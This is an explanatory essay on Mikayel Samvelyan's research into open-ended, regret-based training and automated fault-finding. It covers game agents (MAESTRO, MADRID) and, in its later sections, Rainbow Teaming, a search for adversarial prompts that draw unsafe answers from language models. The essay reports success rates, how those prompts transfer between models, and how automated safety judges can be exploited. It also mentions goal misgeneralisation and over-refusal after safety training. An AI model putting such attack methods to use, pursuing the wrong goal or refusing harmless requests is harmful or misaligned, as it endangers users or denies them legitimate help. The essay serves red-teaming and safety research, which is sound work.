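# Mikayel Samvelyan's case for open-ended and diversity-seeking search as a route to robust and safe AI

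## What does Samvelyan argue, and what do the terms mean?

Open-ended learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which people build systems that keep generating new problems to learn from. In most machine learning, people instead prepare a set of labelled pictures, a body of text or a game with fixed rules, and a program learns from it until its scores stop improving. Mikayel Samvelyan, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that this usual approach is not enough to produce robust AI, meaning AI that performs well in situations, against opponents and on inputs that did not occur in training. He made the case first for agents that play games and later for language models, the programs behind chatbots.

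Samvelyan came to the subject from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs ("agents") learn by trial and error, guided by rewards, how to act in a shared world. After degrees in Yerevan, he took a master's at Oxford. With Shimon Whiteson's group there, he was joint first author of QMIX (2018), a method for training a team of agents to cooperate, and of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (2019), a set of video-game battles that researchers use to compare such methods. His PhD ran from September 2020 to September 2024, according to the European research network ELLIS's profile *Mikayel Samvelyan*. He spent those years at Meta and at UCL DARK, the Deciding, Acting and Reasoning with Knowledge lab at University College London, where Tim Rocktäschel supervised him. He then joined Google DeepMind. In early 2026 his homepage listed him as a Senior Research Scientist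 in the Open-Endedness Team, and his Bluesky profile, as displayed by Flashes in July 2026, still listed him at the company. Rocktäschel has since left Google DeepMind and co-founded a start-up. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), it aims to build AI that improves itself without human intervention.

### The argument

Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), begins with what he calls a "learning wall". When a developer trains a model on a given dataset or environment, its scores rise and then flatten because the model has nothing new to learn from the material. His examples are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, agents trained on Atari games, and his own early work, in which QMIX teaches a team to fight well in SMAC but learning then "stagnates when no new challenges arise". Language models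 can learn from the much larger supply of text that humans have written. He thinks they will still reach the same wall later, because that text is finite and the human ratings and specialist examples that developers use to refine a model afterwards are scarce and expensive.

Some of this is true almost by definition, since an agent can learn nothing more from a task it has fully mastered. The claim that mastering fixed material prepares a model badly for different material is empirical. The claim about the supply of text is also empirical, and it is fairly vulnerable to new developments, because any method that gets more learning out of the same text would delay the point at which the supply limits progress, even without open-endedness.

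He adds that the world holds more situations than anyone could design by hand. A simple count supports this, since a maze on a 15-by-15 grid, in which each square is either wall or floor, has $2^{225}$ possible layouts, or about $5 \times 10^{67}$, and a second player who responds to the first would add still more situations. But the count doesn't show that designing by hand is inadequate. If practice on a few hundred well-chosen mazes taught an agent to solve nearly all the others, a human designer could make enough of them. His argument therefore depends on agents generalising badly from hand-picked samples, and only experiments can show whether they do.

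Samvelyan's main conclusion, which he draws from the wall and the size of the world, is that challenges and solutions should evolve together. As the agent improves, the system should keep finding challenges that suit what the agent can and cannot yet do. This recommendation rests on a further empirical premise, that adapted challenges produce more robust agents than random ones do. Otherwise co-evolution would not be worth the extra trouble, because a computer can already generate endless levels at random, regardless of the agent's progress (researchers call this domain randomisation). Samvelyan reports that the premise holds, at least for the family of methods he works with.

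The rest of his case is about finding faults. A search that can find the levels an agent most needs to practise on should also be able to find the levels where a finished agent fails. He has built tools for both jobs. MAESTRO trains game-playing agents, MADRID looks for weaknesses in agents that have finished training, and Rainbow Teaming does something similar for language models. Experiments can test whether such a search finds faults that ordinary testing misses. That question is fairly independent of everything above, since someone who doubted the learning wall entirely could still want a program that looks for failures.

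Samvelyan's confidence varies. In the closing chapter of the thesis, he calls the insufficiency of hand-made challenges its "core belief", and "belief" seems the right word. In the introduction, he describes open-endedness as "a promising path forward". The abstract of his invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, *Agent Learning in Open-Endedness* (2024), contains a bolder promise of systems capable of "continuous, boundless learning". The thesis ends by suggesting that such systems might open the way to artificial superhuman intelligence.

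### New and learnable

Samvelyan calls a system open-ended if it continuously generates "novel and learnable challenges". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines the same two conditions in terms of an observer watching a system produce a series of artefacts, such as mazes, strategies or scientific theories. An artefact is novel if it surprises an observer who knows the earlier ones. The series is learnable if studying more of its history helps the observer predict it better.

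Both conditions, novelty and learnability, are needed. Television static is always new in its details, but watching it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame, so it isn't learnable. A ticking clock isn't novel, because after a minute it no longer surprises the listener.

Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's play starts to surprise an average human player earlier in its training than it surprises an expert. At some point it also stops being learnable for the average player, who can no longer work out how to improve by studying such a strange style. An oracle that attended only to how often AlphaZero beat it would never be surprised. Once the observer is fixed, the definition becomes objective, and researchers can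 prove theorems about it and run experiments. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree, and ask whether a system could be its own observer. For Samvelyan's game-playing agents, the natural observer is the agent in training, so a good challenge is one that it has not mastered and could still learn from.

The idea draws on earlier work by Kenneth Stanley, whom Samvelyan quotes at the start of his introduction: "Every invention becomes a stepping stone to more inventions". A stepping stone is an earlier find that somebody alters to reach a new one. If nobody can tell beforehand which mediocre find will lead to a good one, it makes sense for a search to keep many of them, provided they differ from each other.

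### Levels and regret

Comparing adapted challenges with random ones requires a precise definition of a challenge. Samvelyan takes his from unsupervised environment design (UED), which Dennis and colleagues introduced. The designer of an environment leaves some of its features open, such as where the walls stand or how a racetrack bends. Each way of setting these free parameters gives one level, a concrete version of the environment that an agent can play. In UED, a program called the teacher chooses the levels automatically and adapts its choices as the agent, called the student, learns. People still design the space of possible levels, so a teacher whose free parameters describe mazes can only produce mazes.

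The teacher needs a rule for preferring one level to another, and the rule at the centre of Samvelyan's work is regret. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), $\theta$ for a level, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that the policy can expect on that level, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than early ones. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = V_\theta(\pi^*) - V_\theta(\pi)$$

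where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy for the level. Regret is the score the agent left on the table.

A more obvious rule would give the agent whatever it does worst at, but that can mean giving it impossible tasks. Given three imaginary mazes, one easy, one hard, and one with its exit walled off, the rule would pick the one with no way out.

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
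| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that picks the level with the lowest score will keep choosing the sealed maze. Every way of playing that maze scores the same, so the agent can never improve there or learn anything from it. A teacher that picks the level with the highest regret chooses the hard maze, where the agent could gain six points. Once the agent has learned to get them, its regret on that maze falls towards zero and another level has the highest regret. The choice of levels therefore adapts to the agent without anyone planning the order.

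In Prioritized Level Replay, one of the methods Samvelyan builds on, the program generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates. It alternates between training the agent on the stored levels and looking for new ones to add.

Regret has to be estimated because nobody knows the best possible score on an arbitrary level. One stand-in, Maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest score the agent has ever reached on the level and subtracts the score the agent currently predicts for itself. Suppose the agent has never scored more than 2 on the hard maze, and predicts 2. The estimate is then zero, the same as for the sealed maze. A single score of 7 would raise the estimate to 5 and bring the maze back into training. On a level where the rewards are partly random, however, one lucky result keeps the estimate too high, even if no policy could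 reliably do better. Another stand-in, positive value loss, measures how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions, so flaws in the current policy distort it too. Samvelyan calls misestimation "a fundamental challenge" for UED and says that it can make the final agent less robust.

Regret also supplies a definition of what a robust agent would be. A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

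$$\pi_{\text{minimax}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

Suppose a specialist policy has a regret of 0 on one solvable maze and 6 on another, while an all-rounder has a regret of 4 on both. The minimax-regret criterion selects the all-rounder, because its worst regret is 4 and the specialist's is 6. But the all-rounder's average regret is higher (4 against 3), so someone who expected to meet both mazes equally often would sensibly choose the specialist. Using minimax regret therefore means choosing to guard against the worst shortfall, even if typical performance suffers. It is still less pessimistic than maximising the worst score. If the collection includes one sealed maze, every policy has a worst score of zero, and that rule no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

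Dennis and colleagues proved that a student follows a minimax-regret policy if teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem does not guarantee that a neural network in training will reach this equilibrium, and it covers only the levels that the free parameters allow.

### Keeping many solutions at once

A search that returns only the worst level is of little use for finding an agent's faults, because it would reveal just one weakness of an agent that has twenty, perhaps in several slightly different versions. Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of methods that look for a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another. The user supplies a function $f(x)$ that gives each solution $x$ a score, called its fitness, and a function $d(x)$ that describes the features in which solutions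 should differ.

MAP-Elites, the QD algorithm that Samvelyan uses, divides the range of features into a grid called the archive and keeps the best solution found so far, called the elite, in each cell. The program first fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an elite at random, mutates (changes) a copy, scores the new solution, and uses the description to find which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or its elite has a lower score, the program puts the new solution there. Otherwise, it discards the new solution.

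In an invented example run, the solutions are mazes, and the archive sorts them into four cells by size (small or large) and wall density (open or dense). Each maze's score is a fixed agent's regret on it, so a high score means the maze exposes a weakness in the agent. The archive starts with two random mazes.

| Cell | Start | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, open | 2 | 2 | 2 |
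| Small, dense | empty | 5 | 5 |
| Large, open | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Large, dense | empty | empty | empty |

In the first iteration, the program samples the small, open maze and adds walls to a copy. The new maze is small and dense, and the agent's regret on it is 5. The small, dense cell is empty, so the program stores the new maze there and leaves the original in its own cell. In the second iteration, the program samples this new maze and stretches it over a larger floor without adding walls, which makes it large and open. The agent's regret on the result is 6, so it replaces the maze in the large, open cell, where the agent's regret is only 3.

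The best large open maze now descends from a small open one, by way of a small dense one, which makes the small open maze an example of what Stanley calls a stepping stone. A search that kept only the best solution would have discarded the small open maze at the start, because it scored 2 when another maze scored 3, and would have lost its descendants too.

The drawback is that someone must choose the features beforehand. In this run, two large, open mazes fall in the same cell even if the agent fails them for different reasons, and the archive keeps only one. A fixed grid also doesn't quite fit the term "open-ended", since four cells can hold only four mazes, however long the search runs. Samvelyan recognizes the problem, and one of the improvements he proposes for Rainbow Teaming is an archive that discovers new features and categories during the search.

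MAP-Elites works on any kind of solution that a program can alter, score and sort, including text.

### From mazes to prompts

Samvelyan crosses from games to language models by way of regret. An adversarial prompt is an input that draws an unsafe, biased or wrong answer from a language model, and he treats it as the counterpart of a level on which a game-playing agent does badly. For every prompt, he reasons, a safe and appropriate response exists, even if it is only a refusal or a neutral reply. That response takes the place of the best possible policy. The distance between it and what the model actually wrote takes the place of regret:

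$$\text{regret on a prompt} = \text{value of the safe answer} - \text{value of the model's answer}$$

On this picture, language models have no equivalent of the sealed maze. If a safe answer is always available and always earns the same top mark, ranking prompts by regret gives the same order as ranking them by how bad the answers are. The search program then only has to identify which of two answers is worse, without estimating what a perfect player would have scored.

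## Does the approach work on game-playing agents?

Samvelyan has tested two of his claims on games. With MAESTRO, he tested whether adapted levels make an agent more robust than random ones do. He then used MADRID to test whether searching for high-regret levels finds faults that ordinary testing misses. Before both, he worked on ways to produce levels.

### Generating and editing levels

MiniHack, a toolkit that Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2021, generates varied tasks for a single agent. A researcher writes a short description, such as a maze with random traps and a bat, and the program builds a new level from it each time, using the monsters, objects and rules of the dungeon game NetHack. In his thesis, Samvelyan reports that standard learning methods solved many of the easier tasks but made no progress on the harder versions. For example, every method learned the small version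 of a task called KeyRoom, but none learned the large one. These failures are weak evidence against hand-made training, because the agents practised on the same full range of random levels they were tested on, so a narrow sample of levels can't explain the failures. If anything, the result suggests that training on endless random levels isn't enough by itself.

Prioritized Level Replay relies on a random generator to produce good levels. ACCEL, which Samvelyan co-authored, also edits levels on which the agent already has high regret and stores the edited versions with high estimated regret (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*). Small changes can therefore turn simple levels into difficult ones, much as in MAP-Elites, though ACCEL has no grid of features to keep the levels varied. It trains one generalist agent and needs only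 a single desktop graphics processor.

### Choosing the level and the opponent together

When two agents play each other, the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. An open field with nowhere to hide is hard against an opponent who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against a defensive one. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) introduced *MAESTRO* to choose the level and the opponent together. It works on two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

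An invented example in the thesis shows what goes wrong if a teacher chooses opponents and levels separately. It gives a student's regret against three opponents on four levels.

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

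A teacher that considers only levels picks level 3, which has the highest average regret. If it considers only opponents, it picks C for the same reason. The student's regret against C on level 3 is 0.4, but its regret against A on level 1 is 0.6. The teacher misses this second pair because level 1 is easy against every other opponent and A is easy on almost every other level.

MAESTRO avoids this by keeping a population of opponents, which are frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Each opponent has its own store of levels on which the student's estimated regret against that opponent is high. Training then repeats these steps:

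1. The program picks an opponent. It favours the one whose store holds the highest-regret level, but gives every opponent a small minimum chance. With ten opponents and the setting from the experiments, the favourite would have a 91% chance and each of the others 1%.
2. Half the time, the program takes a level from that opponent's store. The student plays it and learns from the result.
3. The other half of the time, the program generates a random level. The student plays it without learning, and the program stores the level if the estimated regret is high enough.
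4. After many games, the program freezes a copy of the student and adds it to the population with an empty store.

Freezing the opponents matters because the stores keep old regret scores. In ordinary self-play, an agent plays against its current self, so the opponent changes with every update and an old score soon applies to a match-up that no longer exists. Meeting old opponents again also makes the student less likely to forget how to beat them.

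Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two games. In LaserTag, two players hunt each other through a grid of walls, each seeing only the 5-by-5 area in front of it, and the first to hit the other wins. In the racing game, two cars compete over a lap and may block or push each other. The agents trained only on randomly generated levels, so the 13 human-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks used for testing were new to them, as were the opponents.

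The six baselines each combined one of two ways of choosing levels (at random or with Prioritized Level Replay) with one of three ways of choosing opponents (the agent's current version, all past versions equally, or past versions weighted by how often they win). Samvelyan and colleagues trained each method from scratch ten times for LaserTag and five times for racing, then played every method against every other.

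MAESTRO had the best overall results in both games. The self-play baselines led early in LaserTag, where they updated their policies more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing, it beat all six baselines and its cars spent less time on the grass. The baselines that used Prioritized Level Replay also did better in racing than those with random levels, which fairly directly supports the premise that adapted levels beat random ones. MAESTRO did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues chose its opponents at random or by win rate instead of using its own method. However, these results only compare agents trained by rival methods, and don't show how MAESTRO's agents would fare against a strong opponent from elsewhere.

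More surprisingly, MAESTRO's agents beat specialists that had trained only on the test level, on average across four LaserTag levels and three Formula 1 tracks. MAESTRO's agents had never seen those levels and had the same number of training updates as the specialists. This is the best evidence in Samvelyan's work for the learning wall, because practice on the exact test level helped less than practice on varied levels against varied opponents. It isn't evidence that the levels had to be adapted, since an agent trained on random levels might have beaten the specialists too.

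The levels MAESTRO chose also changed in a way nobody had programmed. In LaserTag, walls became denser throughout training, while the grids first grew and then shrank. Samvelyan and colleagues' explanation is that large mazes test navigation well, but once the opponents are skilled, a small, crowded grid is harder because the players meet sooner and more often.

### What the guarantee covers

MAESTRO includes a theorem that extends Michael Dennis and colleagues' minimax-regret result from levels alone to levels and opponents together. At equilibrium, the student plays a best response in a game where the opponent knows the level in advance and the student doesn't. The result is stronger if both players can see the whole level, because the student then plays an equilibrium strategy on every level that the teacher still uses. Samvelyan credits all the theoretical results to Dennis.

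The stronger version doesn't apply to either game in the experiments, because both hide part of the level from the players. The weaker version depends on reaching equilibrium, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open under what conditions a method like theirs would provably reach it. So the theorem is a good reason to think regret is a sensible target, but the evidence that these agents are robust comes from the matches.

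### When the estimates are wrong

The theorem is about true regret, which the program never measures. MAESTRO estimated regret with Maximum Monte Carlo in LaserTag and positive value loss in racing, and both estimates can be wrong. For example, the LaserTag generator sometimes produces levels where the players can't reach each other. Like the sealed maze, such a level has a true regret of zero. But if the student predicts a score of −0.3 for itself, Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts this from the best score so far, which is 0, and estimates a regret of 0.3, so the useless level looks useful.

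MAESTRO's agents won their matches despite the faulty regret estimates, so the errors can't have ruined the training. They do cast some doubt on the explanation for the wins, because the program may have been choosing levels that were useful for some reason other than high regret. Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, investigated the approximations and turned to a different criterion, learnability, which favours levels the agent can learn from. If learnability works as well or better, there is no practical reason to prefer regret, but the broader case for adapting levels to the agent still holds.

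Even with perfect estimates of regret, a teacher that always picks the maze with the highest regret can get stuck on one where the agent has nothing left to learn. For example, a maze might have two identical-looking corridors, only one of which leads to the exit. A policy made for that maze would take the correct corridor, but the agent has to guess, so its regret stays at, say, 4 however long it trains. If its regret on a second maze is 3 and could fall to zero with practice, the teacher will still keep choosing the first.

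Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study this failure in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their experiments, minimax-regret training stopped making progress too early, while their replacement, ReMiDi, kept learning. ReMiDi keeps the worst-case guarantee and continues to improve the agent on the remaining levels. An agent could stall like this in LaserTag and the racing game, because both have hidden information. MAESTRO has some protection because it chooses stored levels by both regret and how long ago the student last played them.

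### Pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can be skilful on unfamiliar levels but use its skills to pursue a goal its designers didn't want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether regret-based training makes this less likely. Dennis is a co-author of the paper, but Samvelyan is not.

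Their example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. In a new set of mazes, where the cheese is nearly always somewhere else, the mouse still navigates well but goes to the corner instead of looking for the cheese.

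A teacher that maximises regret would respond by moving the cheese away from the corner. The mouse's regret is high only in mazes where the two are far apart, so the teacher would concentrate on those mazes until the mouse learned to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum (0.02 in the example), and the share of revealing levels in ordinary training is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the wrong goal will pass as good enough. But any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will also score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any new mixture of the same levels. This assumes that the agent can see the whole level, and the guarantee is looser when it can't. Training for the best worst-case score doesn't offer the same protection, because the teacher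 can end up concentrating on levels where even the best policy scores badly instead of the revealing ones.

In experiments on small grid worlds, agents trained on random levels learned wrong goals. Regret-based methods reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it, and the more advanced ones failed less often. I would expect this gap between theorem and experiment when the teacher is imperfect.

The theorem also relies on two assumptions that may not hold outside a grid world. First, the space of levels must include some where the right and wrong goals require different behaviour. A teacher that can only put cheese in the corner will never reveal that the mouse is seeking the corner instead of the cheese. Second, the reward must be correct on those levels. If the designers have accidentally rewarded the wrong goal there too, maximising regret will reinforce that goal.

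### Looking for TiZero's mistakes

Samvelyan needed an agent that was already strong to test the search for faults, and chose TiZero, which plays the 11-a-side version of Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Its developers trained it for 45 days, using self-play and a hand-made sequence of practice tasks, and said it had mastered the game. There was still some reason to expect weaknesses, because other researchers had trained agents that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs could easily beat those agents.

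*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, which uses ordinary opponents in strange positions, whereas the attack on KataGo used a strange opponent. MADRID searches over levels with a version of MAP-Elites. Each level is a starting position for the ball and 20 players, and the archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location.

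The search needs a substitute for the best possible policy, and uses 51 reference policies: 48 checkpoints saved during TiZero's own training and three simple bots that come with the game. Each has its own copy of the 160 cells. To score a position, the program lets the reference policy play it against TiZero, then lets TiZero play the same side against itself, and subtracts:

$$\text{estimated regret} = V_\theta(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V_\theta(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

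Here $V_\theta$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, whereas a full match lasts 3,000 steps. If the reference team scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, the estimated regret is 1.

In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal. These figures don't measure how often TiZero plays badly in general, because the search selected positions that were bad for it. On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average.

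Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two baselines. One used random positions. The other kept the archive but filled it with new random positions instead of altered versions of earlier finds. This second baseline did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, which suggests that using earlier finds as stepping stones helped.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the worst cases and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its players always sprinted and tended to block opponents without tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker could walk past three defenders and score.

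The estimated regret is meant to be a lower bound, since the best possible policy would do at least as well as any reference policy, so MADRID can miss faults that none of its 51 reference policies can exploit. Most of these policies are earlier versions of TiZero and may well share its weaknesses. The bots helped here because they readily passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero was reluctant to do.

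Luck is a more serious problem, because each estimate averages only four repetitions and the game is partly random. Suppose that from some position, TiZero and a reference policy are equally good, each scoring half the time and never conceding. The true regret is zero, but the reference policy still has about a 14% chance of scoring at least two more goals in four attempts, which gives an estimated regret of 0.5 or more. If the search tries 30 such positions in one cell, at least one will almost certainly get an estimate that high, and MAP-Elites will keep it. The 90% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high, and replaying the stored positions would show by how much. I doubt that luck explains most of it, because the baseline with an archive also kept its luckiest positions and MADRID still overtook it.

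Finally, some of these positions may never come up in a match. The program places the players at random and then nudges them, without requiring that the result be reachable in real play. That is a good reason not to worry much about an own goal from a bizarre starting position. It's a weaker reason to dismiss the habit of always sprinting, which doesn't depend on an odd arrangement of players and which any opponent could exploit by slowing down.

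Samvelyan and colleagues left fixing these faults to future work, so MADRID doesn't show that training on them would have made TiZero more robust. Samvelyan did test such fixes with Rainbow Teaming, MADRID's successor for language models.

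## Does it find and repair faults in language models?

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies MADRID's method to text, with an archive of adversarial prompts instead of football positions. The paper uses the method mainly for red-teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. One language model, the mutator, rewrites prompts for the target, which is the model under test. Another, the judge, compares two of the target's answers and picks the worse one. The search needs only the target's answers, so it also works on models whose inner workings are secret.

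### A harmless version

One version of the method looks for trivia questions that the target gets wrong. The archive sorts questions by topic (ten of them), by question word (who, what, when or where) and by length (ten bands between 24 and 96 characters). It starts from 256 questions in an existing quiz dataset, and then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a stored question at random and chooses a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current questions are weak.
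2. The mutator rewrites the question to fit the destination, one feature at a time. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
3. The target, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, answers the new question. So does an "oracle", the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model.
4. If the judge finds the question factual and the oracle's answer better, the program stores the question with a score of 1. If not, it stores the question only if the cell is empty, with a score of 0.1.

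One question the search actually found was the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, which the target gave as the USS Enterprise. In a hypothetical next step, the program could send this question to the cell for short history questions beginning with "who", and the mutator could rewrite it as "Who captained the Titanic?" Both models would answer correctly, so the new question would score only 0.1. But it could still serve as a stepping stone if the mutator later rewrote it for the "where" cell as "Where was the Titanic built?" and the smaller model answered incorrectly.

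The full method's archive had a mean score of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for a baseline that wrote every question from scratch. Each stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, so the target failed on about 90% of the full method's questions and a little under 80% of the baseline's. The baseline also left 10% of its cells empty, compared with 3% for the full method.

The oracle does the job that the reference policies did for MADRID, and it has the same limitation. If it gives the same wrong answer as the model being tested, the search misses the fault.

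Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it generates the new solution, which avoids sorting mistakes and keeps the mutator from missing whole categories. But no step in the loop checks whether the mutator's output fits the chosen cell, so an archive may be less varied than its labels suggest.

### Searching for unsafe answers

The safety version has 100 cells, combining ten kinds of harm (fraud, for example) with ten styles of request. It has no oracle, so the judge compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the program gives the judge each pair in both orders and collects several votes.

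After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classed as unsafe the answers that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B gave to about 92% of the stored prompts. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for the larger Llama 2 models. So for nearly every combination of harm and style, a search of this size found a prompt that drew an unsafe answer. The figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would get one, because each archive holds prompts selected from tens of thousands of attempts. They are also weak evidence about current models, since the models tested date from 2023 or 2024.

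Some prompts could have entered the archive by luck, as some of MADRID's football positions probably did, but this time Samvelyan and colleagues checked. They sent each stored prompt to the same models four more times, and between 90% and 96% of the prompts produced at least one answer that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe. Requiring only one unsafe answer in four tries is a lenient test, but luck clearly doesn't explain most of the results.

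Two ablations (versions of the search with one part removed) tested whether stepping stones matter. One generated each prompt from scratch, and the other altered prompts only within their own cells. The full search beat both, so reusing earlier prompts helped, and so did moving them between cells.

The filter against near-copies discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search filled many cells with versions of the same few prompts. A measure of shared wording (1 means complete overlap) rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Judging the two archives by success rate alone would therefore favour the one that reveals fewer distinct faults.

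Several models shared many of the faults. On average, prompts were about half as successful on another model as on the one they came from, though they could transfer far better in one direction than the other. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, while those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A developer could therefore reuse prompts found against a safer model, but those found against a weaker one may be nearly useless.

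### How far to trust the judge

Samvelyan's analogy between unsafe answers and regret holds only to the extent that the judge classifies answers correctly. If the judge labels a harmless answer dangerous, the true regret is zero, but the search will still keep the prompt and build on it.

In another ablation, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a numerical score, Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The resulting archive did better than the original according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. Updates also became rare once prompts reached the maximum score of 1, because no new prompt could beat them. Comparing answers in pairs removes this ceiling and seems to make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit, but the search still depends on the judge.

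To check the evaluators, four of the paper's authors labelled 100 answers. They agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because each person and model labelled roughly 65% to 80% of the answers unsafe, and random labels in those proportions would agree nearly 60% of the time.

Evaluators disagreed more in other tests. In a cybersecurity version of the search, the automatic evaluator counted every prompt as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the target. In another test, Rainbow Teaming generated 1,000 prompts for a public list of 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard counted 66 successes and the list's own classifier counted 8. For PAIR, a rival method using the same mutator, the counts were 14 and 1. Rainbow Teaming had more successes than PAIR by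 either classifier's count, but its own count was about eight times higher with Llama Guard.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic safety judges with about 6,600 human labels and finds that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Many attacks had inflated success rates because the judges classified harmless answers as harmful. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out the easy cases, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. But flagged answers are the kind that a search like Rainbow Teaming collects. The audit didn't include Rainbow Teaming, so the size of the judges' error there is unknown.

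Judges also make the opposite mistake. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Such errors would make a repaired model look safer than it is.

### One round of repair

For the repair experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which gave them 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts in total. They set aside three archives for testing. They had Llama 2 70B write safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts in the other twelve, then trained the 7B model on these examples.

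| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of a fresh search | 92% | 39% |
| School maths problems solved | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge questions answered | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness score (from a reward model) | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The first two rows differ so much because they measure different things. The held-out prompts were new to the repaired model, but they were complete before the repair began and came from the same search as the training prompts, with the same mutator, 100 cells and original target. The fresh search could adapt to the repaired model by trying other prompts when one was refused and keeping whatever worked.

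So 0.3% is a fair estimate of the danger from someone who reuses old attacks of this kind, and 39% is closer to the danger from someone willing to search for new ones. A longer search or a different method might succeed more often. PAIR's success rate also fell from 14% to zero, which is some evidence that the repair helped against other attacks.

The gap supports Samvelyan's broader view that fixed challenges stop being informative once a model has learned from similar ones. A developer who looked only at the held-out prompts would have thought the problem almost solved. The experiment is weaker evidence that repeated repair makes models steadily more robust, as he expects. He and his colleagues completed only one round, as he acknowledges in his thesis, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second would have brought the rate well below 39%.

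### Refusing harmless requests

Every example in the repair data taught the model to refuse, so it may have learned to refuse anything that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. If a helpful answer to that question is worth 10 and a refusal is worth 2, a model that refuses has a regret of 8. A judge that checks only for harm would rate the refusal as safe and assign it no regret. The assumption that a refusal can substitute for the best answer fails whenever the request is innocent.

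The maths and knowledge tests can't detect this problem, because their questions don't look dangerous. The nearly unchanged helpfulness score is more reassuring, but it doesn't measure how the model handles borderline requests either. Samvelyan and colleagues did see the problem in a separate experiment. Giving Llama 2 an old system prompt that stressed safety cut the search's success rate from 92% to 51%, but the model sometimes refused harmless questions.

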